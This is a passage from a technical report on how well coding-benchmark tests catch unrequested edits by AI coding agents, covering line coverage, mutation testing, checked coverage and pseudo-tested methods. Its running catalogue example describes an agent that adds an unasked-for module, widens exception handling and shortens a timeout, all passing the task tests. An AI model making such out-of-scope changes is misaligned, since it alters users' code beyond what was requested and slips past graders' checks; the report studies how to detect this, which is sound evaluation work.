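| Tests | All mutants detected | In needed blocks | In unneeded blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tests in the test files the agent edited | 45.6% | not reported | not reported |
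| Tests the agent added or changed | 68.1% | 73.2% | 31.2% |
| Task tests | 77.1% | 83.4% | 31.2% |
| Task tests and probes | 84.7% | not reported | not reported |

The task tests missed about 17% of the mutants in needed blocks and 69% of those in unneeded blocks, so a mistake in unneeded code is about four times as likely to get past them. The tests detected 88.5% of the mutants that altered a condition, but only 66.3% of those that altered a constant, the kind of change the catalogue agent made to the timeout.

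The agents' tests caught 102 (22.7%) of the mutants that the task tests missed. Adding the agents' tests to a benchmark's own would help find later damage to the code, but someone would first have to remove the ones that require unrequested behavior.

The task tests detected 31.2% of the mutants in unneeded blocks, even though the same tests pass when the whole block is removed. For example, removing an extra type check may make no difference for the tested inputs, but reversing its condition would make the function reject all of them. The tests therefore do cover some unneeded blocks.

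## Measuring test coverage of the lines the agent changed

Undoing a patch block by block takes a separate test run for each block. A coverage tool, which records the lines a program executes, can find some of the changes that the task tests miss with two runs, one on the agent's version and one on the original. It can't find all of them, because a test may execute a line without checking what the line does.

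### The measure

Coverage here means the share of agent-touched lines that the task tests execute. Agent-touched lines are the executable lines that the patch adds, changes or removes, so comments, blank lines and docstrings don't count.

Let $L_{\text{new}}$ be the lines that the patch adds or changes, as they read in the patched program, and let $L_{\text{old}}$ be the lines that it removes without replacing. *C* is again the starting code with the test patch applied, and *a* is the agent's patch. Let run(ℓ, *R*) mean that at least one task test executes line ℓ on code *R*. Then

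$$\text{coverage}(a) = \frac{|\{\ell \in L_{\text{new}} : \text{run}(\ell, C \circ a)\}| + |\{\ell \in L_{\text{old}} : \text{run}(\ell, C)\}|}{|L_{\text{new}}| + |L_{\text{old}}|}.$$

The formula requires both versions of the program, as DiffTestGen's union coverage does. In *Edit, But Verify*, Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur (2026) describe a task that asked for a new method, `save_table`. Five of the 12 models whose answers they examined also deleted the existing method `print_table`. A coverage report on the patched program alone would not show that deletion, because the deleted lines are no longer in the program.

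A diff shows a changed line twice, once as removed and once as added. The formula counts it once, in its new form. SWT-Bench and DiffTestGen count it in both versions, which avoids matching old lines with new ones but gives a changed line twice the weight of an added one.

### Collecting the data

The procedure has six steps:

1. Apply the agent's patch, reset the test files, and run the task's test command under a coverage tool. Do the same on the starting code without the agent's patch.
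2. Record which test executed each line, and discard the records of tests that don't affect the grade.
3. Look up each agent-touched line in the records.
4. Drop the lines that can't execute.
5. Count every executable line in a file that no test loads as uncovered.
6. Mark whether each line is inside a function that the reference patch also changes.

The run on the starting code doesn't depend on the agent, so a benchmark needs to do it only once per task.

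The second step matters because the test command runs whole files, including tests on neither list. Mündler and colleagues count an average of five existing tests per task that fail both before and after the reference patch. If one of these tests executes a line the agent changed, that shouldn't count as coverage, because the test's result doesn't affect the grade. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026), a comparison of agent-supported and human-written pull requests, records coverage separately for each test, using a program that saves and resets the coverage data at the beginning and end of every Java test.

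When a statement runs over several lines, the coverage tool may report only the first line as executed, so a change to the third line of a five-line function call can appear untested even when the tests run it. *ADAPT* (Haratian, Akar and Tüzün, 2026), a tool that writes tests for pull requests, solves this by matching each changed line to the statement it belongs to.

Coverage reports can omit files that no test loads, because some coverage tools list only the files that the program loaded unless the user names the directories to include. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a system that gives agents coverage feedback while they work and labels these files. One sample report lists functions with eight, seven and six uncovered lines, each with the note "no test loads this file".

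Benchmarks in several languages also need several coverage tools. *SWE-ABS* (2026) uses separate tools for Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript and converts their output to a common format. Go's tool reports ranges of lines and the TypeScript tool reports positions in the file, so small differences in coverage between languages may come from the tools.

### Coverage of the catalogue patch

The agent changed 40 lines in the library catalogue patch. The task tests execute all 10 lines of the paging fix and 9 of the 12 lines in the rewritten record helper, missing the 3 in its exception handler.

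| Change | Agent-touched lines | Lines the task tests execute | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paging fix | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Wider exception handling | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| New module | 17 | 0 | 0% |
| Shorter timeout | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Whole patch | 40 | 20 | 50% |

The tests run every line of the requested fix and 10 of the 30 lines (33%) in the three unrequested edits. If the tool left out `cache.py` because no test loads it, the patch would appear to have 87% coverage (20 of 23 lines).

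### Why SWT-Bench's change coverage leaves out extra edits

SWT-Bench already reports a figure called change coverage, but agents on that benchmark write tests rather than fixes. The figure measures how much of the developer's fix those tests execute.

Let $X_r$ and $X_a$ be the executable lines that the reference patch *d* removes and adds, *S* the project's existing tests, and *T* the agent's new tests. Write $c_S^R(\ell)$ for the number of times the tests *S* execute line ℓ on code *R*, where *R* is the original code. Change coverage is

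$$\Delta C = \frac{|\{\ell \in X_r : c_{S \cup T}^{R}(\ell) > c_S^{R}(\ell)\}| + |\{\ell \in X_a : c_{S \cup T}^{R \circ d}(\ell) > c_S^{R \circ d}(\ell)\}|}{|X_r| + |X_a|}.$$

A line counts in the numerator if adding the new tests makes it run more often than before.

This formula counts only lines from the developer's patch. Suppose the developer fixed the catalogue by changing ten lines of `fetch_all`, and the task tests execute all ten. Coverage would be 100%, and it would stay at 100% even if the agent's unrequested module had 1,700 lines instead of 17.

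Replacing the developer's patch with the agent's wouldn't be enough to fix this. Mündler and colleagues treat a line as executable only if the existing tests or the developer's new tests run it. This conveniently drops documentation and configuration from a reference patch, and it leaves only 1% of tasks with nothing to measure. On an agent's patch, it would also drop code that no test runs, which matters most here. If no test in the catalogue project had run the exception handler or the new module, those 20 lines would disappear from the denominator, and coverage would be 20 out of 20. A grader should therefore use code analysis instead of test runs to decide which lines are executable.

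*MULTI-SWT-BENCH* (Kusama, Nakashima and colleagues, 2026) still uses the reference-based version, applying it to tasks in eight programming languages. The most successful combination in the paper was Claude Code with the model Claude Opus 5. When its tests reproduced the reported bug, they executed an average of only 59% of the lines the developer changed. A fail-to-pass test can therefore leave much of a fix unexecuted, and it isn't guaranteed to cover an agent's other edits.

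### Lines that run on import

The shorter timeout has 100% coverage in the catalogue table, but no test depends on it. The timeout line is at the top level of its file, so it runs when Python imports the file, and pytest triggers that import before starting the first test.

New files can gain coverage in the same way. Suppose five of the 17 lines in `cache.py` are top-level lines and a listed test imports every module in the project. Coverage of the patch would rise from 20 to 25 of its 40 lines, or 62.5%, even though no test calls any function in `cache.py`.

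A grader can separate the two cases by recording which lines each test executes. In the catalogue patch, tests execute 19 lines, and importing the package executes one more. The grader should import the package before the tests start. Otherwise, the records will attribute all of a file's top-level lines to the first test that loads it.

Import-only lines need their own category, separate from uncovered lines, because tests can detect changes to some of them. If the agent had raised the default page size from 20 to 50, that line would also have run only on import, but a pass-to-pass test would have caught the change.

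### What an unexecuted block proves

Coverage gives a firm answer for a block that no test executes. Let *t* be a deterministic test, meaning one that always behaves the same way on the same code. Run it on the agent's program, and again on the same program with block *u* undone. If *t* executes no line of *u* in either version, it must give the same result on both:

$$\text{exec}(t, C \circ a) = \text{exec}(t, C \circ (a \ominus u)).$$

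The proof compares the two runs step by step. They start in the same state at the same line. Suppose they have matched so far. The next line is outside *u*, so it is identical in both versions and changes the state in the same way. Both runs then move to the same line, because they could diverge only by entering *u*, and neither does. The runs therefore match at every step, including every assertion.

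If this holds for every task test, undoing the block can't change the grade. The share of blocks that no test executes is therefore a lower bound on the share that the tests miss. In the catalogue patch, this argument applies to the new 17-line module. The tests also miss the other two unrequested edits, for a total of 30 lines, but coverage can't show this because the tests execute part of each edit.

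Goel and colleagues warn that coverage metrics don't distinguish code that tests execute from code that the task requires, so it's a mistake to treat a covered line as necessary. The lower bound avoids this mistake because it relies only on uncovered lines, but it doesn't show that an uncovered block is unrequested.

#### Exceptions to the argument

The proof assumes that a block can affect a test only by running. This isn't true of tests that read the source code, which can fail because of a line that never runs. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur found 16 problems in EDIT-Bench, a benchmark of short code edits, whose tests inspect the program's text or syntax tree. In one problem, a model used Python's recommended method for logging an exception, and the test failed because the source didn't contain the exact text `traceback.format_exc()`.

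Python itself has a few exceptions too. A syntax error anywhere in a file stops the file from loading. Adding `yield` to a function changes what a call to it returns, even if the `yield` line never runs. Assigning to a variable inside a function can make Python treat that variable as local throughout the function, which may break another line in it. Graders could check for these cases by comparing the compiled code outside the block in the two versions.

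Other errors come from the measurement. If a test starts a second process that the coverage tool doesn't follow, lines that ran will look uncovered. Removed lines are also hard to measure, because a fail-to-pass test often stops at the bug in the original code, before reaching a removed line that it might have executed if the bug had been fixed. The safest check for a block that removes or replaces code is to undo only that block in the agent's version and trace the tests again. A purely added block needs only one run on the agent's version, because undoing it would restore no old lines to execute.

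### How well existing tests cover agents' pull requests

The largest measurement of this kind comes from ordinary software projects. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) studied pull requests that five coding agents submitted on GitHub. They obtained coverage results for 213 merged pull requests in Java and 1,664 in Python.

For each pull request, the researchers ran the project's entire test suite and checked which of the added lines it executed. If the agent had also changed tests, they ran the suite again without those changes to see how much of the coverage came from existing tests and how much the agent's tests added.

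| | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Added lines that existing tests execute | 61.5% | 27.0% |
| Coverage in the median pull request | 71.1% | 0% |
| Changed files with no added line executed | 18.5% | 54.2% |
| Pull requests that include tests: coverage without the agent's tests | 70.5% | 24.8% |
| Pull requests that include tests: coverage with the agent's tests | 86.1% | 34.5% |
| Pull requests that include tests: share where the agent's tests raised coverage | 35.9% | 22.5% |

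In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, existing tests executed none of the added lines. By the lower-bound argument, passing those tests provides almost no evidence about what the added code does.

Many of these lines are probably in files that no test loads. Dipongkor and colleagues found that tests missed 58% of the import statements and 54% of the definitions among the added Python lines. Most such lines run as soon as Python loads the file, so miss rates that high are hard to explain any other way.

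Error handling had some of the worst coverage in both languages. In blocks that catch exceptions, tests missed 86% of lines in Java (of only 43) and 81% in Python (of 1,356). Tests are therefore especially unlikely to execute an edit like the catalogue agent's wider exception handler.

Agents often added tests that didn't cover any more of the lines they had added. This was true of about three-quarters of the Python pull requests whose tests didn't improve coverage. In the corresponding Java pull requests, the existing tests often already covered all the added lines. In the rest of these Java pull requests, agents deleted 82 tests and added 31.

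These figures can't be used as estimates of coverage on SWE-bench. Many of the Python pull requests add features, and existing tests covered less of these than of bug fixes (18% compared with 36%, among pull requests that include tests). SWE-bench tasks also come with developer-written tests for the fix, and their projects are better tested. Mündler and colleagues found that existing tests execute about 70% of the lines in the code that developers later patched. But Dipongkor and colleagues ran whole test suites, while SWE-bench grades with tests from a few files. They also counted only added lines, so deletions don't affect their results.

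### Coverage in code-editing benchmarks

The oldest measure that resembles coverage of the lines an agent changed is ExcessCode, from *Can It Edit?* (Cassano, Li and colleagues, 2023). It is the fraction of changed lines that the tests didn't execute, calculated for model edits that passed the tests. The paper's benchmark, CanItEdit, has 105 Python editing tasks, each with a detailed and a short version of the instructions.

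Treating uncovered lines as excess is more reasonable on CanItEdit than on SWE-bench, because Cassano and colleagues required each task's tests to execute every line of the reference solution. A line in a model's edit that the tests don't execute is therefore probably not in the reference solution. It might still be useful, for example if it checks for invalid input.

The published values are hard to interpret. With detailed instructions, GPT-4 scored 0.15 and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 0.47. One small model scored 2.79, although a fraction can't exceed 1. The code printed in the appendix divides the number of uncovered lines by the length of the full diff listing, including unchanged lines, and that ratio shouldn't exceed 1 either. The code also wouldn't run as printed, because Python can't take the length of the generator that the comparison function returns. The values may be percentages, in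 which case GPT-4 left only 0.15% of its changed lines uncovered.

The margins of error are also wide (0.09 for GPT-4 and 0.34 for GPT-3.5-Turbo), so the scores don't clearly separate those two models. *Applying the Chinese Wall Reverse Engineering Technique* (2025) later used the same measure and reports an ExcessCode of 0.31 for Gemini 2.5 Pro with detailed instructions.

#### EDIT-Bench

Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur measured coverage on both CanItEdit and EDIT-Bench, whose 108 core problems come from requests that developers made in their code editors. EDIT-Bench doesn't publish reference solutions, so for each problem that had been solved by at least one model, they had one of the models that had solved it generate new edits until one passed all the tests. This gave them 91 edits to run under a coverage tool.

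| | CanItEdit | EDIT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of tests per problem | 13 | 4 |
| Median coverage of the whole file | 100% | 40% |
| Median coverage of the edited lines | not reported | 85.7% |
| Average coverage of the edited lines | not reported | 64.9% |

The EDIT-Bench average is well below the median because some problems have very low coverage. In 11 of the 91 problems, the tests executed none of the edited lines, and in 39 they executed less than 75% of them.

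Low coverage wasn't always due to careless testing. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur used an AI model to sort the 39 low-coverage problems by cause, and it attributed 35 to deliberate choices by the test writers. The tests for 16 of those problems inspect the source code, the tests for 14 check only the final outcome, and the tests for five replace much of the program with stand-ins. The researchers confirmed by hand that the tests for the other four problems were inadequate. For one of the four, the tests never execute the new logic and check for a setting that the original code already had.

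Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur also judged that 59% of the low-coverage test suites would miss changes outside the region the user asked to edit. That figure relies on an AI model's reading of the tests, and they acknowledge that planting faults outside the edited region would measure it better.

### How ADAPT uses coverage to improve tests

ADAPT uses coverage to find gaps in a set of tests and fill them. Its agent reads a pull request and writes tests for it, and a checking tool runs those tests on the code before and after the change. Once at least one test fails before the change and passes after it, the tool reruns only the fail-to-pass tests under a coverage tracer. It then shows the agent the text of the changed lines that those tests didn't execute, and the agent writes more tests to reach them.

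Haratian and colleagues compared ADAPT with an earlier tool, ChaCo, on 137 pull requests from the Python projects pandas, SciPy and Qiskit. ADAPT's tests executed every changed line in 115 of them (83.9%). ChaCo starts from the developers' tests and tries to cover only the lines they miss, and it reached that goal in 109 (79.6%). The difference is small, and each tool succeeded on some pull requests where the other failed. Both used GPT-5 mini, a fairly weak model by current standards, so complete coverage of a typical patch is probably easy to achieve today.

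The comparison used existing pull requests from these projects rather than agents' answers to benchmark tasks. ADAPT would be risky for grading an agent's patch because it treats the new code as the specification. If the agent shortened a timeout without being asked, ADAPT might write a test that requires the shorter timeout. A benchmark could safely use the list of unexecuted lines, but someone would have to base the new tests on the issue and the program's old behavior.

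### What is known about SWE-bench

Nobody appears to have published the share of agent-changed lines that the tests execute in SWE-bench or a similar whole-repository benchmark. Dipongkor and colleagues say that such benchmarks don't measure whether tests exercise the code that agents introduce, and they recommend that future benchmarks report this. Several studies have measured something similar.

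| Study | Whose changes | Which tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mündler and colleagues | developers' | tests written by models and agents |
| Cassano and colleagues | models' edits to single files | the benchmark's own |
| Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur | one passing model edit per EDIT-Bench problem | the benchmark's own |
| Dipongkor and colleagues | agents' merged pull requests | the project's full test suite |
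| Haratian and colleagues | existing pull requests | newly generated fail-to-pass tests |

The EDIT-Bench figures are probably the closest match, because they describe model-written edits that passed a benchmark's own tests. But each edit changes a single file, and the researchers produced the edits to use in place of missing reference solutions, not to compare models.

Goel and colleagues' results from undoing code blocks put an upper limit on part of the missing figure. On SWE-bench Verified, they counted about 26% of the blocks in accepted patches as unneeded. Undoing a block that no test executes can't make a test fail, so every such block must be among that 26%. The task tests therefore leave at most about 26% of the blocks completely unexecuted.

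The same reasoning gives an upper limit of about 62% for blocks outside the functions that the developer changed and 18% for blocks inside them. The true shares are probably lower, because tests can execute a block and still pass without it, as they do with the catalogue agent's shorter timeout. These limits can't be converted to shares of lines because blocks vary so much in length.

### A reporting format for benchmarks

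A single percentage would hide the differences that matter most for unrequested edits. A benchmark could instead publish a small table for each patch, with rows for the location of the lines and columns for how they ran. For the catalogue patch, it would look like this:

| Location of the agent-touched lines | Total | Executed during a test | Executed only on import | Not executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
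| Functions the developer also changed | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Elsewhere in existing files | 13 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| New files | 17 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Whole patch | 40 | 19 | 1 | 20 |

The table shows that the tests mainly cover the fix and that most of the unexecuted code is in a new file. The benchmark should also list the unexecuted lines, so that a reviewer can start with the code the tests provide no evidence about.

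For a whole benchmark, the following figures would be useful for each agent's resolved tasks:

- coverage over all agent-touched lines together, and the median per patch
- the share of patches with at least one block that no task test executes
- the share of lines that only fail-to-pass tests reach, since no listed test of existing behavior runs them
- the same figures for the developers' patches
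- the number of tasks left out because the tests wouldn't run properly under the coverage tool

Both the overall figure and the median are necessary because they can differ a lot. In Dipongkor and colleagues' Python sample, tests executed 27% of the added lines overall, but none in the median pull request. Measuring coverage of the developers' patches as well shows how much code the task tests normally miss. If the tests execute 70% of the developers' lines and 65% of an agent's, most of the 35% of the agent's lines that they miss is due to the benchmark, not the agent.

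Coverage should stay separate from the resolve rate. If an issue asks for handling of a rare error that no task test triggers, an agent that adds it may get lower coverage than one that ignores the request. Rewarding high coverage would then encourage agents to leave out code that users need.

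## Why a tested line can still hide a changed behavior

Even a line that a test runs may go unchecked. Suppose the agent that fixed `fetch_all` in the catalogue package had also added a line that sorts the results by title:

```python
def fetch_all(query):
    records = collect_pages(query)
    records.sort(key=lambda r: r.title)   # unrequested
    return records

def test_last_page():
    assert len(fetch_all("maps")) == 45
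```

The server sends the most relevant results first, but the new line sorts them alphabetically before users see them. The test runs this line, so a coverage report would show the line as tested. However, the assertion checks only the number of results, which sorting doesn't change. The test passes whether the line is present, removed, or changed to sort in reverse.

### Checked coverage

In 2011 David Schuler and Andreas Zeller proposed a stricter measure called checked coverage, which counts an executed statement only if it helps produce a value that an assertion checks. *A Brief Survey on Oracle-based Test Adequacy Metrics* (2022) describes the procedure. A tool records a test run, then works backward from each assertion through every statement that the checked value depended on. These statements form a "slice" of the program. Checked coverage is the number of different statements in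 the slices divided by the number of executed statements. *Silent Success* (2026) cites Schuler and Zeller's opening example, which has 83% statement coverage but 0% checked coverage because no computed result reaches an assertion.

A slice shows which lines a value depends on, but a test can depend on a line and still miss a change to it. The sorting line modifies the list whose length the assertion checks, so a tool that treats the list as a single object would probably count the line as checked, even though sorting never changes the length.

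*Covered Is Not Checked* (Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain, 2026) uses an experiment instead of slices. Its tool, Veritas, takes a branch, a point where a condition sends a program one way or the other, and forces it to go the opposite way. Veritas then reruns the tests that reached the branch. It counts the original outcome as checked only if the program takes a different path and this causes a previously passing test to fail.

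Veritas found that developers' tests in 11 Java projects checked 79.8% of the 32,944 branch outcomes they executed. For another 18.2%, every test still passed when the program took a different path. The remaining 2% gave no clear result. Even among the 2,609 methods whose branch outcomes had all been executed, a third had at least one that could change without a test failing. One such method, `Option.toString`, builds a text description of a command-line option. The tests execute all eight of its branch outcomes but check only that the text exists and how it begins, so they miss changes to seven of the eight.

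Rahman and colleagues also computed slices for six of the projects. The slices marked 2,531 branch outcomes as checked, but for 482 of these (19%), no test failed when Veritas forced the branch the other way. The slices also left out 4,763 outcomes that the tests did check, mostly because the branch was inside the comparison that the assertion called.

### Pseudo-tested methods

A cruder experiment is to remove a method's entire body. The method is pseudo-tested if the tests execute it but none fails when the body is gone. Niedermayr and colleagues introduced the term in 2016. Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues repeated their study in *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods* (2018), covering more than 28,000 methods in 21 Java projects, and found pseudo-tested methods in every project.

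Their tool empties the body of each method that the tests execute. If the method has to return a value, the tool makes it return fixed values, such as 0 and then 1, and runs the tests on each version. The method is pseudo-tested only if the tests pass on every version. In an example from the paper, a list class calls `incrementVersion` whenever the program adds an item. The test adds an item, which runs `incrementVersion`, and checks the list's size, but no assertion checks the version number.

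An agent could rewrite a pseudo-tested method completely, and the tests would still pass as long as the new code didn't crash or interfere with something else they check. The experiment needs only one or two test runs per method, but it misses methods that the tests check only in part. For example, an empty version of `fetch_all` would return no results and fail the test, so the method isn't pseudo-tested, but no test checks the order of its results.

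Developers from three of the projects reviewed 101 pseudo-tested methods and thought only 30 were worth the effort of better tests. Many of these gaps evidently matter little to the people who maintain the code. They matter more in a benchmark, because the code being graded comes from an agent and nobody has reviewed it.

### The debate over coverage and fault detection

If tests often run code without checking it, high coverage may be a poor indicator of how many faults they catch. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) investigated this in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, using five large Java programs. They drew random subsets of each program's tests, 1,000 at each size from three tests upward, or 31,000 in all. They then measured each subset's coverage and the share of mutants it detected.

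Larger test subsets execute more code and detect more mutants, so coverage and mutant detection can rise together even if coverage itself has no effect on detection. Comparing only subsets of the same size always weakened the correlation, usually to a low or moderate level. For the date library Joda Time, the correlation fell from at least 0.80 to about zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. Stricter kinds of coverage, which count branches and conditions instead of statements, made almost no difference.

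Inozemtseva and Holmes also calculated detection using only the mutants on lines that the tests execute. This measure is more relevant to unrequested edits because it shows how closely the tests check the code they run. Its correlation with coverage was generally low among subsets of the same size. For the database HSQLDB, it was negative (−0.35) even across all sizes, so the subsets that executed more code tended to check it less closely. The fact that a benchmark's tests execute 90% of one patch and 50% of another is therefore little reason to think they check the executed part of the first patch more closely.

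Rahul Gopinath and colleagues took a more favorable view of coverage at the same conference. *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014) argued that developers usually want to judge the set of tests they have and seldom compare several sets for one program. Across many open-source projects, statement coverage predicted mutant detection better than the other coverage measures did. *Should We Use Mutation Score Instead of Coverage* (2015), a blog post by a mutation researcher, points out that Inozemtseva and Holmes also found a strong correlation until they held the number of tests fixed. Holmes and Gopinath later worked on the problem together. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to estimate the probability that a set of tests meeting a given goal, such as full coverage, will detect a particular fault.

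Most of this debate is about the quality of a whole test suite, but someone grading a patch needs to know about particular lines. For that purpose, the two sides differ little. Inozemtseva and Holmes still recommend using coverage to find code that the tests neglect, and object only to treating high coverage as proof of good tests.

### Altered reference patches that still pass

In *Probe to Generate*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for behavior that the tests in SWE-bench Verified don't check. Their tool, PROBE, alters each task's reference patch to change its behavior, then runs the task's existing tests on the result. Some alterations come from 32 fixed rules, such as replacing a condition with `False`. The language model GPT-5 mini writes the others, with instructions to produce a plausible but slightly wrong fix. PROBE discards duplicates, cosmetic changes, and versions that a model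 judges equivalent to the reference patch.

At least one altered patch passed the tests in 385 of the 500 tasks (77%). The model produced such a patch for 380 tasks, and the fixed rules for 50. Some of these patches may be harmless, because PROBE relied on a model to judge whether their behavior differed. The evidence is firmer for 211 tasks (42%), for which PROBE also generated a usable test that passes on the reference patch and fails on an altered one.

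Li and colleagues studied a sample of 77 tasks to find out why the existing tests had accepted the altered patches.

| Cause | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests try too few inputs | 43 (55.8%) | django-11239: the tests use one encryption setting for a database connection and no others |
| The tests skip part of the code that the patch affects | 15 (19.5%) | django-11095: the tests never use the default behavior |
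| The assertions are weak | 13 (16.9%) | django-9296: a test checks the contents of some pages but not whether they are `Page` objects |
| The tests run in an unrealistically clean environment | 6 (7.8%) | django-10973: no database password is set before the test starts |

The fix for the task django-11095 lets a project supply its own version of the method `get_inlines()`. If the project doesn't, Django uses a default that preserves the existing behavior. The tests cover only a custom version, so an agent could add the new option correctly, break the default for everyone who doesn't use the option, and still resolve the task.

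A coverage report would show code that the tests skip, but it often can't show the other causes. In scikit-learn-14496, for example, the existing tests ran the relevant code, but their inputs gave the same result whether the program rounded a number or cut off its decimals, so the tests couldn't distinguish a right version from a wrong one.

Coverage was also low. In the 211 tasks with a usable new test, the developers' tests executed an average of 40.8% of the lines in the patch region, and adding PROBE's tests raised this to 51.6%. The paper defines the patch region as the whole function around a modified line but describes coverage as a share of the modified code, so it is unclear which lines were counted. These tasks were the ones with demonstrably weak tests, so the figures shouldn't be applied to the whole benchmark.

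### Adding coverage, then adding mutants

*SWE-ABS* gives some idea of how much coverage and mutants each contribute. The researchers first had GPT-5 write new tests for each of the 500 tasks. They then added tests for relevant lines that the first set hadn't executed, and finally tests designed to reject mutants, which here are wrong fixes, written by the model, that pass the existing tests. At each stage, they ran the tests on patches that SWE-bench had accepted from 30 agents.

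| New tests | Tasks with at least one newly rejected patch | Average fall in resolve rate |
|---|---|---|
| First set | 190 | 10.34 points |
| First set and tests for unexecuted lines | 198 | 11.30 points |
| All of these and tests for mutants | 251 | 14.56 points |

Targeting coverage added eight tasks, and targeting mutants added another 53. The comparison is somewhat unfair to coverage, because the model was told to cover as many unusual cases as possible in the first set and may have left few lines unexecuted. Even so, many wrong patches passed after the tests were extended to reach the relevant code.

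The fix for the task astropy-14365 should make a file reader accept the word `NO` in any mix of upper and lower case. One mutant accepts only `NO` and `no`. The existing tests use exactly those two spellings, so they execute the line that makes the comparison but don't detect that `No` fails.

### Why these studies don't measure unrequested edits

Both studies start from the reference patch, so they examine the behavior that the developer changed. PROBE discards any altered patch that touches another file or adds a separate block. *SWE-ABS* looks for relevant lines only within the function or class that the developer modified, and it drops mutants unrelated to the issue. Its instructions to the model that judges relevance exclude a changed parameter unless the issue specifies the original value, so they would exclude a mutant that shortened the catalogue's timeout.

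These filters make sense for finding wrong fixes, which are mostly what the new tests found. SWE-ABS examined 100 of the newly rejected patches and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. In django-16527, for example, the agent made a mistake in the requested work. A button should have depended on permission to add an object instead of permission to change one, but the agent's patch required both.

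PROBE's tests also caught many patches that did too little. In django-11276, an agent changed the format that `escape()` produces but didn't update `urlize()`, which has to read that format. *SWE-ABS* rejected 19.8% of the accepted patches, and PROBE lowered the resolve rates of ten agents by 4.2 to 9.0 points. Neither result estimates how often agents make unrequested edits.

### A three-way label for the lines an agent changed

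To study unrequested edits, a grader could put the mutants on the agent-touched lines instead. Each line would get one of three labels:

- *not executed*: no task test runs the line
- *executed but unchecked*: a task test runs the line, but no mutant of it makes an assertion fail
- *checked*: at least one mutant of the line makes an assertion fail

Rahman and colleagues divide branch outcomes in much the same way. The grader can assign the first label from the coverage records described earlier. For every other line, it would make a few mutants, for example by changing a constant, reversing a condition or deleting the statement. It would then run the task tests that execute the line and stop at the first failed assertion. A line that the agent deleted can't be mutated, so the grader would restore it and check whether an assertion fails.

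Veritas also accepts a crash as evidence that a test detects a change, but a failed assertion is better evidence here. An unrequested edit in an accepted patch didn't crash any of the task tests, so their ability to catch crashes is weak evidence that they would catch such an edit. In the sorting example, a mutant that sorted by a nonexistent field would crash the test, even though no assertion checks the order. When Rahman and colleagues switched off every assertion in their 11 projects, the tests still detected between 10% and 60% of a separate set of faults, mainly because the faulty code raised errors.

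The labels for the original catalogue patch might look like this, assuming that each executed line of the paging fix and the record helper has a mutant that changes the number of results:

| Change | Not executed | Executed but unchecked | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paging fix | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Wider exception handling | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| New module | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Shorter timeout | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Whole patch | 20 | 1 | 19 |

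The timeout line had full coverage but is now in the unchecked column, because changing its value makes no test fail.

A checked line can still belong to an unrequested edit, as nine lines of the record helper do. "Checked" also means only that the tests would catch some change to the line. They may well miss the change the agent made, so the grader should also undo each block and rerun the tests.

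The label does seem to indicate where tests miss faults in general. Rahman and colleagues planted other kinds of fault, such as wrong arithmetic, in code controlled by the branches they had tested. In all 11 projects, locations controlled by an unchecked branch outcome were 12 to 55 percentage points more likely to contain a fault that the tests missed.

#### Cost

The catalogue patch has 20 executed lines. With three mutants per line and 30 seconds per test run, labeling the lines would take up to 60 runs, or half an hour. For an agent that resolved 400 tasks with patches of this size, labeling would take about 200 hours of computing time, or 17 hours with 12 runs at once. Stopping at the first failed assertion would reduce this, since the tests probably check most lines of a fix.

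*SWE-ABS* took 18.5 minutes and $2.50 per task, or about $1,250 for the benchmark, including having a model write tests and mutants. This is a one-time expense because the reference patch never changes. Agents edit different lines in every patch, so each new agent would need its own mutants. Fixed rules could generate them without model fees, and benchmark maintainers could save time by labeling only a random sample of patches.

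#### Equivalent mutants

Some mutants, called equivalent mutants, behave exactly like the original program. Inozemtseva and Holmes give the example of a loop that counts up from zero by one and stops when `index == 10`. Changing the condition to `index >= 10` doesn't change the loop's behavior, so no test can detect the mutant. A line whose mutants are all equivalent would be labeled "executed but unchecked" even if the tests were perfect. No program can identify every equivalent mutant, because the problem is undecidable.

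Inozemtseva and Holmes assumed that any mutant a project's full test suite didn't detect was equivalent to the original code. This removed up to 35% of the mutants in a program from their study. A grader can't make the same assumption about the task tests, because a change to any line those tests don't check would then count as equivalent.

*SWE-ABS* had three models vote on whether each mutant was equivalent, and its automated judgments matched human ones on 98 of 100 mutants. The models need to read the code because a mutant's description can be wrong. In matplotlib-20826, the model that wrote the mutant described a change to how grid lines work, but its code differed from the reference patch only by a missing comment.

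Even with good filtering, "executed but unchecked" means only that there is no evidence that the tests check the line. Rahman and colleagues inspected 22 branch outcomes whose changes no test had detected. In 11 cases, the tests would have needed a different input. In eight, the change didn't affect any result that mattered. For example, it might skip a shortcut, but the longer calculation gave the same answer. One case was a measurement error. Only two had a visible difference that a better assertion could have caught on the existing inputs.

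### Tests for what should stay unchanged

Coding agents are the obvious candidates to write tests for the unchecked lines. Goel and colleagues found that agents' tests catch some mutants that the task tests miss. However, agents' tests are often weak on the behavior that an unrequested edit is likely to damage.

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) evaluated agents on 90 test-writing tasks. An agent's tests had to pass on the working code and fail after the benchmark replaced the relevant code with a version that does nothing, which is essentially the check for pseudo-tested methods. They also had to cover a list of requirements written by software engineers. The most successful agent, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex, passed 44% of the time. Newer models probably do better, since Claude Opus improved with each release over the eight months the researchers tracked.

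Raghavendra and colleagues found that agents usually test what a function should do but seldom test what it should not do or what should stay unchanged. The agents' assertions are also often too weak to detect broken code.

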